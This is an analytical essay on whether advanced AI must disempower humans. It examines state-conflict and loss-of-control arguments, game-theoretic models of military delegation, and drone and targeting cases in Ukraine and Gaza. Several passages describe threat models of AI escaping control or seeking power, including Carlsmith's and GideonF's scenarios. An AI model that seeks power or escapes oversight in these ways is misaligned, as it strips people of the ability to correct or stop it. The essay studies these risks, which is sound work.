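# Whether Advanced AI Must Disempower Humans: The Arguments from State Conflict and Loss of Control

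## What the argument claims

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means that people lose the ability to command resources or to influence what happens to them. An accident or a seizure of power could cause it. Some writers think it will happen anyway, even if nobody wants it and AI systems do exactly what their operators tell them. They usually argue that competition between states will cause it. In this argument, a government that fears destruction by a rival cannot risk slow decisions, and people decide slowly, so the government removes them from the decisions that matter most.

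Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI systems come to make decisions faster and better than humans do.
2. States in mortal rivalry, each fearing that the other could destroy it, therefore delegate: they give AI systems the authority to decide without a human approving each decision.
3. The human overseers who remain become ceremonial. They keep formal authority over the AI's decisions, but the decisions would come out the same without them.
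4. Alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what a given person or group wants, does not prevent any of this.
5. Humans cannot reverse the change once it has happened.
6. So human disempowerment is inevitable.

The premises are different kinds of claim. Premise 1 is empirical. Researchers can time and score decisions one task at a time, and AI is already ahead on many tasks. But "better" needs a standard. There is a clear one for telling a missile from an airliner, but none that both the army and the foreign ministry would agree on for deciding whether to accept a ceasefire. Premise 3 is also empirical, but it depends on how often officials with the power to overrule an AI actually do so. Premise 4 is partly philosophical, because it depends on what it takes for people to govern themselves and whether getting what they want is enough. Premise 5 is a forecast about institutions, skills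 and the willingness of rivals to step back together.

Premise 2 is strategic, since what one state should do depends on what it expects the other to do. Writers differ widely in how strongly they assert it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects AI inside critical military systems within a few years because a state that abstained would be completely dominated by its adversaries. He thinks the promise to keep a human in the loop is about as likely to hold as the old promise not to connect AI to the internet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) claims that military leaders who compare humans with AI will "inevitably conclude" that AI should replace the humans. But the paper argues for arms control, so it treats the leaders' conclusion as inevitable while leaving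 open what states will do.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes a narrower claim, and only as a hypothesis. Its case is strongest for fragile states in long wars, which might use AI for administration, intelligence and coordination because they have run short of people and attention. They would be delegating out of exhaustion, which is not quite the mortal fear in premise 2. If these states insist on human approval, people may keep the power to override the AI or de-escalate.

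Even if all five premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion. Premise 2 is about states, and mostly about war, while the disempowerment in step 6 also covers courts, wages and schools. The argument needs a reason to extend the result from military decisions to the rest of life. One candidate is the competence argument, which holds that decisions pass to whatever makes them best, so humans lose control once AI decides better, even without war. A similar candidate is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state. The version that relies on premise 2 is the state-conflict argument.

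Someone can take these dangers seriously without accepting step 6. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, with 272 participants. One of them named gradual disempowerment as a failure that cheap controls rarely address. That expert put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 percent if things go on as they are and 5 percent with pragmatic countermeasures.

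### The better-known route, through misaligned AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the more familiar argument for human disempowerment in six premises. Its premises are that by 2070 it becomes feasible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, make plans, and model what power over humans would achieve; that there are strong incentives to build them; that systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet still look attractive to deploy; that some deployed systems do seek power in such ways; that this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity; and that this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six are true at about 5 percent, and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. The argument depends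 on AI systems having problematic objectives, which they would seek power to achieve because power is useful for almost any objective. In the state-conflict argument, generals and ministers hand over authority for reasons that look good to them at the time. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, which would answer Carlsmith's argument but not premises 2 to 5 of the state-conflict argument.

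### What people would lose, and which people

Suppose AI multiplies the world's output a thousandfold while the share that humans direct falls from all of it to one percent. People then control ten times the resources they had before but decide only a hundredth of what happens. This is relative disempowerment, a loss in people's share of influence, which can happen even as they grow richer. Disempowerment is absolute when people can no longer count on food, shelter and safety. The state-conflict argument, if it works, establishes only relative disempowerment. To establish absolute disempowerment, it needs a further premise about what happens to the other 99 percent of output, and that premise is harder to defend the better aligned the AI is.

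Bales instead classifies disempowerment by the kind of power involved. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the team but does not disempower the players, because they consent to it and it is used for their benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build a decent life, from food and shelter to friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Step 6 is about disenfranchisement, which is a demanding standard to meet. Bales was writing about AI systems that seize power, and concluded that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to have extremely strong power, and that the case for expecting this is only speculative. The standard is just as demanding if humans hand over power voluntarily, because AI must still end up running nearly everything.

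Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense also excludes dictatorship. If one person's whims still steer civilisation, humanity has not lost its influence, however little everyone else has. That outcome is power concentration, in which a few humans hold power through AI and most have none. The two outcomes are easy to confuse because the same delegation to AI can produce either. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagines people delegating more and more to the tools of the top two AI companies, which dulls their own thinking and increases the owners' influence. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, describes a dictatorship that lasts indefinitely because the government no longer has to worry about strikes, protests or a disloyal army. Premise 2 alone supports power concentration at least as much as it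 supports a loss of power for everyone. A president who replaces the general staff with AI and can still switch it off has gained power. For all humans to lose power, premise 3 has to be true even of those at the very top, including the president.

How much control people could lose to AI depends on how much they have now. In a comment under GideonF's post, David Manheim points out that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably get a particular company to switch off a particular data centre today, and that a supermajority could not do it quickly. Power is already concentrated, and Manheim thinks AI has had little to do with that so far. David Krueger, a co-author of work on gradual disempowerment, replies that technologies for processing information and modelling people have been turning money into influence for some time. Krueger sees AI as largely a continuation of that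 trend, and contrasts this with the view of another researcher, David Duvenaud, that things change once humans become redundant. If the trend simply continues, people have the usual remedies, such as elections and antitrust law, but these may fail if redundancy is a break from it, because they have always worked through people whom the powerful needed.

In a separate literature, "disempowerment" means something smaller. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "situational disempowerment" in single conversations with AI assistants, where a chat leaves someone with a distorted picture of the world or a judgement at odds with their own values. This definition concerns outcomes, whereas the state-conflict argument is about capacities. A person who loses a skill without either effect therefore does not count as disempowered under the paper's definition.

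### Control and the decision loop

Loss of control, as most writers on AI use the phrase, is a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that make consequential decisions. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that this literature seldom explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. Setting a goal that is certain to happen anyway, such as the sun rising, does not count as control.

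On their account, whoever is in control needs four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them later
- a working control loop, in which something senses the surroundings, something decides, something intervenes, and the cycle starts again
- enough capacity to cope with whatever the surroundings throw up, which they call requisite variety after the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby
- parts whose goals fit the goals of the whole

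Control weakens when any of these fails. A heating system that reads the temperature once a year lacks requisite variety, however powerful its boiler.

These terms make premises 1 and 2 fairly precise. An officer who faces an attack at machine speed is like the thermostat that reads the temperature too seldom. Replacing the officer with AI restores the capacity to respond, but a part with more freedom of action also has more room to depart from the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment that any organisation has to manage.

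The same framework suggests a reply. Control exists at different levels, and giving it up at a lower level can help keep it at a higher one. A shepherd with a dog does not steer each sheep but still moves the flock. Similarly, a government that stops approving individual interceptor launches might have more control over whether its cities survive. Chin and colleagues also hold that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without direct control over AI systems. So even if humans no longer control the AI, it takes a further argument to show that they have lost control. Much depends on whether people can still change the goals. If AI systems reliably deliver what a population asked for twenty years ago, but the population can no longer ask for anything else, it has lost control by this definition, however content it is. Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when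 fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms the courts.

Military writers use a concept similar to the control loop, the decision loop of observing, judging, deciding and acting, which goes back to the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. If a missile-defense battery fires only when an operator approves, the operator is "in" the loop. If it fires unless the operator intervenes, the operator is "on" the loop. An operator who can neither approve nor intervene is "out of" the loop. Delegation begins with the move from "in" to "on". These labels describe the rules, and practice can differ. An operator who has only half a second to use a veto is formally on the loop but effectively out of it. An operator whose approval is required for every launch, but who always gives it regardless of what the screen shows, is in the loop but is also the ceremonial overseer of premise 3.

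### Aligned to whom

The term "aligned AI" is incomplete without saying whose wishes the AI follows. These may be the operator's, the state's or humanity's, which quickly diverge in a war. Even if two rival governments each had perfectly aligned AI that did exactly what they wanted, they would still be rivals, with more capable armies. Chin and colleagues distinguish vertical alignment, between a whole and its parts, from horizontal alignment, between one part and another. In this example, each state is vertically aligned with its own AI systems, but the two states are not horizontally aligned with each other.

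AI aligned to humanity as a whole would undercut premise 2, since it would not help one state destroy another. But humanity has no government to state its wishes, and a state that fears destruction has little reason to adopt a system that gives its enemy's interests equal weight. This is the most solid part of premise 4. It shows that aligning AI to a state does not remove the pressure to delegate, but not that the people of that state stop governing themselves once their government has delegated.

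GideonF, writing as a scholar in the AI-safety research programme MATS, tries to close that gap by assuming a modest kind of alignment. Engineers know how to build powerful AI that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent it. The systems also do at least roughly what their "principals", the humans with access to the off-switch, want. GideonF then lists eight pathways by which humanity still permanently loses its influence. On one of them, so much of life depends on the systems that no principal dares to switch them off. On another, organisations that ever use their veto lose out to organisations that never do, so the veto remains only a formality. GideonF presents these as idealised scenarios and does not estimate how likely any of them is. Not all eight support premise 4, because in one of them competition drives developers to build systems too powerful for their alignment methods,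 which brings back misaligned, power-seeking AI.

### When delegation becomes permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) argues that delegation to AI becomes existential only when people have permanently lost the means of revising it. Delegating to surgeons, pilots and central banks is not usually seen as the end of self-government, because people keep ways of changing the arrangement. The paper defines permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic way to restore it. People might still be alive, prosperous and formally in authority. For delegation to lead to permanent disempowerment, consequential authority must pass to AI, meaningful human agency must erode, and the realistic ways of restoring it must then disappear. The paper argues that each step needs its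 own evidence.

Their notation keeps two questions apart. H(t), a number between 0 and 1, stands for how much effective influence humans have at time t. Q stands for the probability that humans avoid permanent loss of that influence, given some hazardous process F:

Q = P(no permanent loss | F), so P(permanent loss | F) = 1 − Q.

Nobody has calibrated H, and the scale doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. Separating H from Q is still useful. A country that turns its air defence over to AI for a three-month war but keeps its trained crews has a low H in that domain and probably a high Q. If ministers still decide every important question while the last engineers who could run the power grid by hand retire, the country has a fairly high H but a falling Q.

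Premises 2 and 3 are about H, while premise 5 is about Q and is much harder to support. As Sienicki and Sienicki say of collapsed civilisations, failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible; that claim needs an explanation of why recovery would stay out of reach. GideonF similarly accepts that fully automated organisations could run for an arbitrarily long time without permanently disempowering humans, so long as humans hold a veto and might one day coordinate to use it. GideonF doubts that they would, because their position resembles a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each principal does best if the others use their vetoes first while its own automated organisation keeps running.

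## Why states under threat would take humans out of decisions

A government that lets AI systems fight without human approval may be less likely to lose a war, but it is more likely to lose control of its own forces. According to the state-conflict argument, a government in enough danger will accept that risk. The argument depends on three assumptions: AI decides faster or better than people do, a rival may hand decisions to AI first, and defeat means destruction. A government with no such rival could wait until AI was safe, and one that could survive defeat could keep people in charge even if it lost some battles as a result.

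### How competition acts on states

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that competition forces groups to adopt new technologies. Most groups can ignore a new technology for a while, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. Dafoe named this theory "military–economic adaptationism" in academic work from 2015. Critics of the idea that technology determines history often say that technology only opens a door, and that nobody has to walk through. Dafoe replied in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

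Competition can work by elimination. If states that wait for human approval lose wars to states that don't, then after enough wars only states that delegate these decisions to AI remain, even if no government understood why it won. But this takes a long time, and there are too few great powers for luck to average out, so one botched campaign could destroy the state with the better army. States have also rarely annexed other states entirely since 1945.

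This process works much faster if governments foresee the danger and adapt before any war. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to make themselves less vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. Their claim covers technology in general, most of which states get from abroad. A ruler who buys railways or telephones still commands the army, so this is only weak evidence that rulers will adopt something that commands in their place. Adapting in advance also depends on what governments believe about AI. A government that wrongly thinks AI is better than its officers will delegate and weaken itself. If it wrongly thinks its officers are irreplaceable, it may not delegate until it learns from a war that AI can replace them.

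Dafoe limits the theory to large scales. Competition may narrow the range of armies that survive across many states and long periods, but a particular government in a particular decade still has real choices. The theory is therefore a poor guide to whether the United States or China will require human approval for air strikes in 2035. This offers only limited reassurance, because the conclusion that disempowerment is inevitable doesn't depend on when it happens.

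### The case for delegating

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said combat could become too fast for people. Warships already have an automatic air-defence mode for attacks that leave the crew no time to respond. Scharre expects such automatic combat to spread until, several decades from now, thousands of drones on each side react to one another along an entire front. Humans could change the drones' general instructions but not intervene in the fighting, like a coach on the sidelines. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for people a "battlefield singularity".

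Each side's automation gives the other a reason to automate. Scharre writes in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026, from the think tank Center for a New American Security) that drone swarms would overwhelm human defenders, so adversaries would respond with more autonomy. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines whose decisions were bad but faster. If speed alone can win, states would face pressure to delegate decisions to AI even if its judgement were poor.

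Scharre considers human control of warfare essential and treats all this as a danger. In *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue instead that the United States should lead the way on "empowered military AI", which makes lethal decisions independently. They expect it to surpass human commanders because human brains tire, forget and get emotional, and no technology removes those limits. They also think human approval will create bottlenecks in fast, complex operations, and they quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

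Their remaining reason is that America's rivals will be highly motivated. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, their rulers have reason to fear their own soldiers, and both governments fear an American lead. Even without a foreign rival, a government that is short of recruits or afraid of a coup would want autonomous forces, which makes it more likely that some state will be the first to delegate decisions to them. But a ruler who automates the army to prevent a coup would not want an army that nobody controls, and would presumably want to be sure of being able to shut it down.

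Nuclear strategists have added other motives. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, warn that Russian and Chinese modernisation is rapidly shortening the time American leaders have to react to an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose point is discussed in a War on the Rocks article, held that the more automatic a state's response is, the less an enemy gains by testing its resolve. By this reasoning, delegation is attractive because people cannot take the decision back.

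Hill and Gerras call AI's superiority in war "inevitable", but they do not claim to have shown that AI will outperform commanders. They want the military to find out by testing AI against human experts in simulated battles, and they estimate that concluding AI is not better would take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions. They are right that human superiority is an untested assumption, but AI superiority is one too.

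### The choice as a calculation

Let p be a state's chance of winning a war if humans keep approving decisions, and q its chance if it delegates. Defeat costs L. Delegation adds a risk r of losing control of the AI, which costs C. The expected cost of keeping humans is (1 − p)L, and the expected cost of delegating is (1 − q)L + rC. Delegating is cheaper if

(q − p)L > rC

The left side is the harm the state avoids by losing fewer wars, and the right side is the harm it expects from losing control.

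If losing control is exactly as bad as defeat, L and C cancel and the test becomes q − p > r. A state facing annihilation then decides just as it would if less were at stake. The fear of destruction therefore affects the decision only by changing the ratio of L to C. In a border skirmish, defeat does little harm and a runaway military is a disaster, so a government has good reason to be careful, but that reason disappears when defeat also means the end of the state.

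Suppose delegating decisions to AI raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 but carries a probability r of losing control of the AI. If r is 0.02, the state should delegate even if losing control is almost five times as bad as defeat. If r is 0.15, it should keep humans in charge unless defeat is more than one and a half times as bad as losing control.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example with the same structure, involving artificial superintelligence, or AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States is about to build it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds it, and it considers the result equally bad whether or not China controls the system. A state that puts its own survival first will go ahead, because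 it sees less risk in building the system than in holding back. Someone who gives more weight to humanity would set C far above L. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind with the first atomic test. If C is ten times L, the state in the earlier example should delegate only if r is below 1 percent.

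Adding the two risks together double-counts the cases in which the state would both lose the war and lose control of its AI. Losing control matters only if the state would otherwise have survived the war. Assuming the two dangers are independent, its chance of surviving with AI in charge is q(1 − r), and it should delegate if this is greater than p. With r at 0.15, the chance is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, so delegating is now slightly better. This correction matters much more for a state that expects to lose. If delegation raises its chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.2, it should accept any risk of losing control below 50 percent. Desperate governments are therefore the most likely to delegate to AI they know is unsafe.

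The calculation also assumes that war is certain. If the AI could escape control in peacetime too, a state with L = C and r = 0.02 should delegate only if it thinks war is more than 20 percent likely, because the 10-point advantage helps only in war. The state could instead build the system and leave it switched off until war began, but a surprise attack might come before anyone switched it on.

### When the rival faces the same choice

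Suppose two equally strong states face this choice, with L and C both set at 100 and r at 0.02. If both keep humans, each has an even chance of defeat and an expected loss of 50. If only one delegates, it has a 40 percent chance of defeat and a 2 percent chance of losing control, so its expected loss falls to 42 while its rival's rises to 60. If both delegate, their military advantages cancel but each still risks losing control, so each has an expected loss of 52.

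| Expected cost (A, B) | B keeps humans | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps humans | 50, 50 | 60, 42 |
| A delegates | 42, 60 | 52, 52 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state loses less by delegating, whatever its rival does. If B keeps humans, A loses 42 by delegating and 50 by keeping humans. If B delegates, A loses 52 by delegating and 60 by keeping humans. So both delegate, and each loses 2 more than if both had kept humans.

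The game can repeat, and a risk that seems small in one round then accumulates. Suppose the two states match each other through ten such steps, and each step carries an independent 2 percent risk of losing control for each state. They still have even odds in a war, but each now has about an 18 percent chance of having lost control.

The dilemma exists for any r between 0 and 0.1. At 0.15 it disappears, because delegating leaves a state worse off than refraining, whatever its rival does. Real decision-makers may not follow the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI models into strategic dilemmas, includes a prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons. The model advises a defence minister who must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment while the rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended rapid deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits.

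An AI that escapes control might harm other states as well as its owner. Suppose it harms both states equally, and r is again 0.02. A lone delegator still loses 42, but its rival now loses 62, and if both delegate, each loses 54. Delegating remains the better choice whatever the rival does, because a state cannot protect itself from its rival's AI by keeping humans in charge of its own. An agreement not to delegate would now reduce each side's loss by 4 instead of 2, but each would be just as tempted to break it.

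Katzke and Futerman nevertheless argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. The game above gives this result only if the risk of losing control exceeds the military advantage and the second state to delegate adds little to a danger that already threatens both. For example, suppose r is 0.15 and the second state adds nothing. Each side then loses 50 if both hold back and 65 if both delegate. If only one delegates, it loses 55 and its rival loses 75. Each state would therefore delegate only if it expected the other to.

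These assumptions fit a superintelligence that could overpower every army on Earth. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to give its owner a decisive military advantage would be exceptionally dangerous if it escaped control, and that the rapid progress needed to produce it would leave little time to develop controls. The assumptions fit two air-defence networks much less well, because each can malfunction separately and mostly endangers its own side. The prisoner's dilemma is the better model for military AI of that kind.

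The calculation rests on three premises. First, for q to exceed p, AI alone must do better than AI with a human, which is harder than doing better than a human alone. A state that keeps human approval can still use AI to find targets, draft plans and recommend actions, so p already includes that help. Second, if the advantage comes from speed, speed must also decide wars. Third, the rivals must be unable to verify each other's restraint, since otherwise they could agree to keep humans in decisions and hold each other to it. Scharre thinks verification would be hard, though not impossible, because a rule about human control lies in software and procedures, which an outsider cannot count like missile silos. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related problem of trust, in which a state tries to convince its rival that it would not exploit a decisive advantage from AI.

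### Does AI alone beat AI with a human?

Many American commanders instead predict that teams of humans and machines will have an essential advantage, according to *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024). The usual reasoning is that each has abilities the other lacks, so together they should outperform either alone.

Hill and Gerras reject that inference in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The title refers to a television comedy scene in which two workers cannot keep up with a conveyor belt and start hiding the chocolates in their clothes. Hill and Gerras argue that officers who cannot slow the flow of decisions would also improvise. They might approve recommendations in batches, defer to the AI without checking, or change its settings without permission. The approval step would then still take time but add little judgement. This is plausible, but Hill and Gerras support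 it with psychology and anecdotes, not with an experiment comparing the two arrangements.

Such an experiment would have to measure how often the AI is right, how many of its mistakes human review catches, and how many decisions the delay makes useless. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI makes the right decision 95 percent of the time, and a human reviewer catches half its mistakes without ever overruling a correct decision. Review raises accuracy to 97.5 percent. But if the delay makes one decision in ten useless, the success rate falls to about 88 percent, and the AI does better alone. Review improves the success rate only if delay spoils fewer than about one decision in 40. If the AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, the limit falls to about one in 2,000. Better AI therefore makes human review harder to justify even if combat gets no faster. However, this calculation counts every mistake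 equally, and a reviewer who rarely catches an error may still be worth having if one of those errors would have started a war.

In *Meat versus Machines*, Gerras and Hill also challenge the quality of human judgement. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that even crude statistical methods consistently matched or beat the predictions of clinicians and other professionals. They also cite Daniel Kahneman's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: a predictable environment, repeated practice and prompt feedback. War rarely offers any of these. But Meehl compared experts with formulas, which leaves open whether a formula does better without an expert to check it. The lack of feedback is also a problem for AI. Gerras and Hill reply that AI can learn from more mistakes because it can survive them. In peacetime, however, it would have to make those mistakes in simulations, which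 are only as realistic as their designers' assumptions about the enemy.

Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, two other members of the War College faculty, reached a different view after running many wargames. In *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, a podcast from the college's online journal, War Room, they say that AI is excellent at control, such as processing data and speeding up staff work, but cannot master command. They worry that machines will rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous. Another of the college's experiments, described in Military Strategy Magazine, found that the language models it tested lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and dependable long-term memory. Newer models may well have overcome those weaknesses, but the worry about rushed decisions would remain even with a much better model.

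A state can also lose a capability altogether if the AI that provides it makes mistakes. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and CNAS recounts that the military then effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Operators were in the loop both times but did not fully understand what the system was doing, so the case is stronger evidence of the harm from unreliable automation than of the value of human approval.

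The premise is most convincing for missile defence and much weaker for decisions about escalation. Scharre notes that a commander can tell an officer to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and the officer will make some sense of the instruction. AI may learn to do the same, but this is hard to test because there are few real crises to test it on. A state could also delegate missile defence, gain much of the military advantage, and still have people decide whether to bomb the enemy's capital. The state-conflict argument needs a separate reason why states would hand that decision to AI as well.

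### Does speed decide wars?

Hill and Gerras warned on a War Room podcast in 2024 that slowing AI to human speed means losing. The American advance on Baghdad in 2003 shows how large an advantage speed can be. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre describes how American bombing destroyed Iraqi headquarters and radio links, leaving Iraqi commanders to react to events that were already over. But the Americans were also making decisions at human speed. They gained their advantage partly by slowing the enemy down, which a military can often do without speeding up its own decisions.

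Much of the enthusiasm for speed may not come from evidence. In Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, a participant in four futuristic war games complains that the games assumed digital speed was an advantage instead of testing whether it was. A government that plans from such games could delegate decisions to AI because of an advantage that its planners wrote into the rules.

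Physical distance also limits how fast a war can go. Scharre estimates that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of salvos several hours, and even a lightning ground invasion days. AI will not shorten these times much, because aircraft propulsion improves slowly. If an invading army needs a week to reach the capital, its commander gains little from deciding in a millisecond whether to invade. The engagements along the way may still be too fast for people, and their effects add up, but a general or a minister has time to think between them.

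Factors other than speed also decide many wars. Scharre was among the analysts who expected Russia, which was stronger on paper, to defeat Ukraine in 30 days. But Ukraine had better morale, leadership and unit cohesion, and the war became one of attrition. Drones have helped keep the front line still, because neither side can gather troops for an attack without the other seeing them. The military historian Trevor Dupuy took a similar view of technology in general. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* reports that he considered innovation crucial but did not think technology itself had decided success or failure in battle, with the possible exception of the hydrogen bomb.

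AI might weaken this evidence by replacing the people whose morale mattered. Scharre cites the scholar Kenneth Payne, who argues that the will to fight has often favoured defenders, because they are protecting their homes, and that tireless drone swarms would remove this advantage. Scharre is not sure Payne is right. People would still live in the cities under attack, and their willingness to keep suffering would affect when a government gave up. Scharre expects that even highly automated wars will end only after people have suffered and died.

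Scharre expects attackers and defenders in cyberspace to hand over control much sooner than armies on the ground. Russian cyberattacks have disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds, without an army having to cross a border first. For ground warfare, he puts anything like a battlefield singularity perhaps 30 or 40 years away. He blames much of that delay on the armed forces, which buy equipment slowly and cling to old identities. The US Air Force, for example, has its drone pilots wear flight suits and sit in something like a cockpit on the ground. Better AI will not do much to speed up changes in military purchasing or culture.

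Extreme speed can also endanger the side that has it. Trading algorithms have set off "flash crashes", market collapses too fast for people to stop, and exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which autonomous forces escalate a clash before either government understands it. No equivalent mechanism exists to halt a war. Delegation would then make war more likely as well as change who wins it, and the inequality leaves out that added risk.

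Speed matters most when a government has only minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack is real. Human judgement has also been valuable in that situation. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model might have reasoned as well as Petrov. Scharre agreed that it might, but doubted that it would do so reliably, since nobody has training data on surprise nuclear attacks.

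Scharre suggests using AI differently in such a crisis, by giving it all the warning data and having it make the strongest case that the alarm is false. An officer could then check within minutes for a training tape left in the system or a research rocket that looked like a missile. Used this way, faster AI raises p as well as q and gives a frightened government less reason to take the officer out of the decision.

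## How far armed forces have handed over decisions

By December 2026 a few weapons were choosing their own targets in combat, and the US military was using software to propose targets by the hundred. There is no public evidence that any government has let AI decide whether to start a war, what a campaign should achieve or whether to use a nuclear weapon. The inequality (q − p)L > rC would predict roughly this order. A drone that hits the wrong lorry does little harm to the army that launched it, so even a modest military gain justifies the risk. If AI started the wrong war, the state could lose everything it was trying to protect.

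### Drones in Ukraine

Pilots of small attack drones steer by video and often lose the signal just before impact, in many cases because of enemy jamming. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone into it even if the signal fails. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers about this. According to its figures, reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, the hit rate is 10 to 20 percent without autonomous guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. One or two drones can then do a job that would otherwise take eight or nine, and a guidance module costs $50 to $100.

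The pilot still chooses the target, and the software takes over only the aiming, as heat-seeking missiles have done for decades. Ukraine's Hornet drones leave more to the software, which may choose an individual target, such as a lorry, within an area that officers have chosen. An analyst at the defence-intelligence company Janes says Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards an area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto the Russian military targets they find (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

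Russia has gone further. *Lethal algorithms*, by the weapons-technology expert McAuliffe, describes a Russian drone called the V2U that can select and attack targets by itself after launch. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered V2Us found a computer running AI software. The versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator, so operators could not intervene after launch. The analysts are not neutral, but they are unlikely to be mistaken about whether a drone has a radio. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that a Ukrainian drone also selected targets over Crimea without contact with a pilot, though it is not in mass production.

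Ukrainian guidelines require a person to verify the target before the final attack, which they can do only while the drone has a link to its operator. Russia doesn't require people to verify each target, and counts a weapon as under human control if they can set its parameters or deactivate it. People lose this kind of control over a drone without a radio once it launches. McAuliffe recounts that in July 2026, Russian operators chose a general area in Zaporizhzhia and a drone's software chose where to strike within it. The drone killed three civilians at a petrol station. Deaths like these barely affect Russia's calculation because the harm falls on Ukraine.

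Such weapons are still uncommon. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and made about two million drones in total. McAuliffe thinks AI-guided drones remain a small percentage on both sides, although nobody has reliable numbers. CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, but some of its evidence dates from 2024, before the V2U appeared. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this does not establish whether the drones over Kyiv did so.

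Drones are being given decisions because jamming cuts them off from operators who could otherwise choose the targets, and slow human thinking has little to do with it. This makes the pressure to delegate stronger in one way than the state-conflict argument usually assumes, because an enemy can create it deliberately. An army that insists on human approval under heavy jamming loses the use of the weapon, rather than just fighting more slowly. But jamming is likely to drive the handover only so far, because it can't interrupt a general and a minister talking in the same room. Even for drones, an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain for the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might go wrong and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

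### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known account of AI choosing people to kill is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, an AI system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that in the first weeks of the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

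If that error rate held across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male would have caught very few of these mistakes, but it was quick. One officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 18 years at an hour each.

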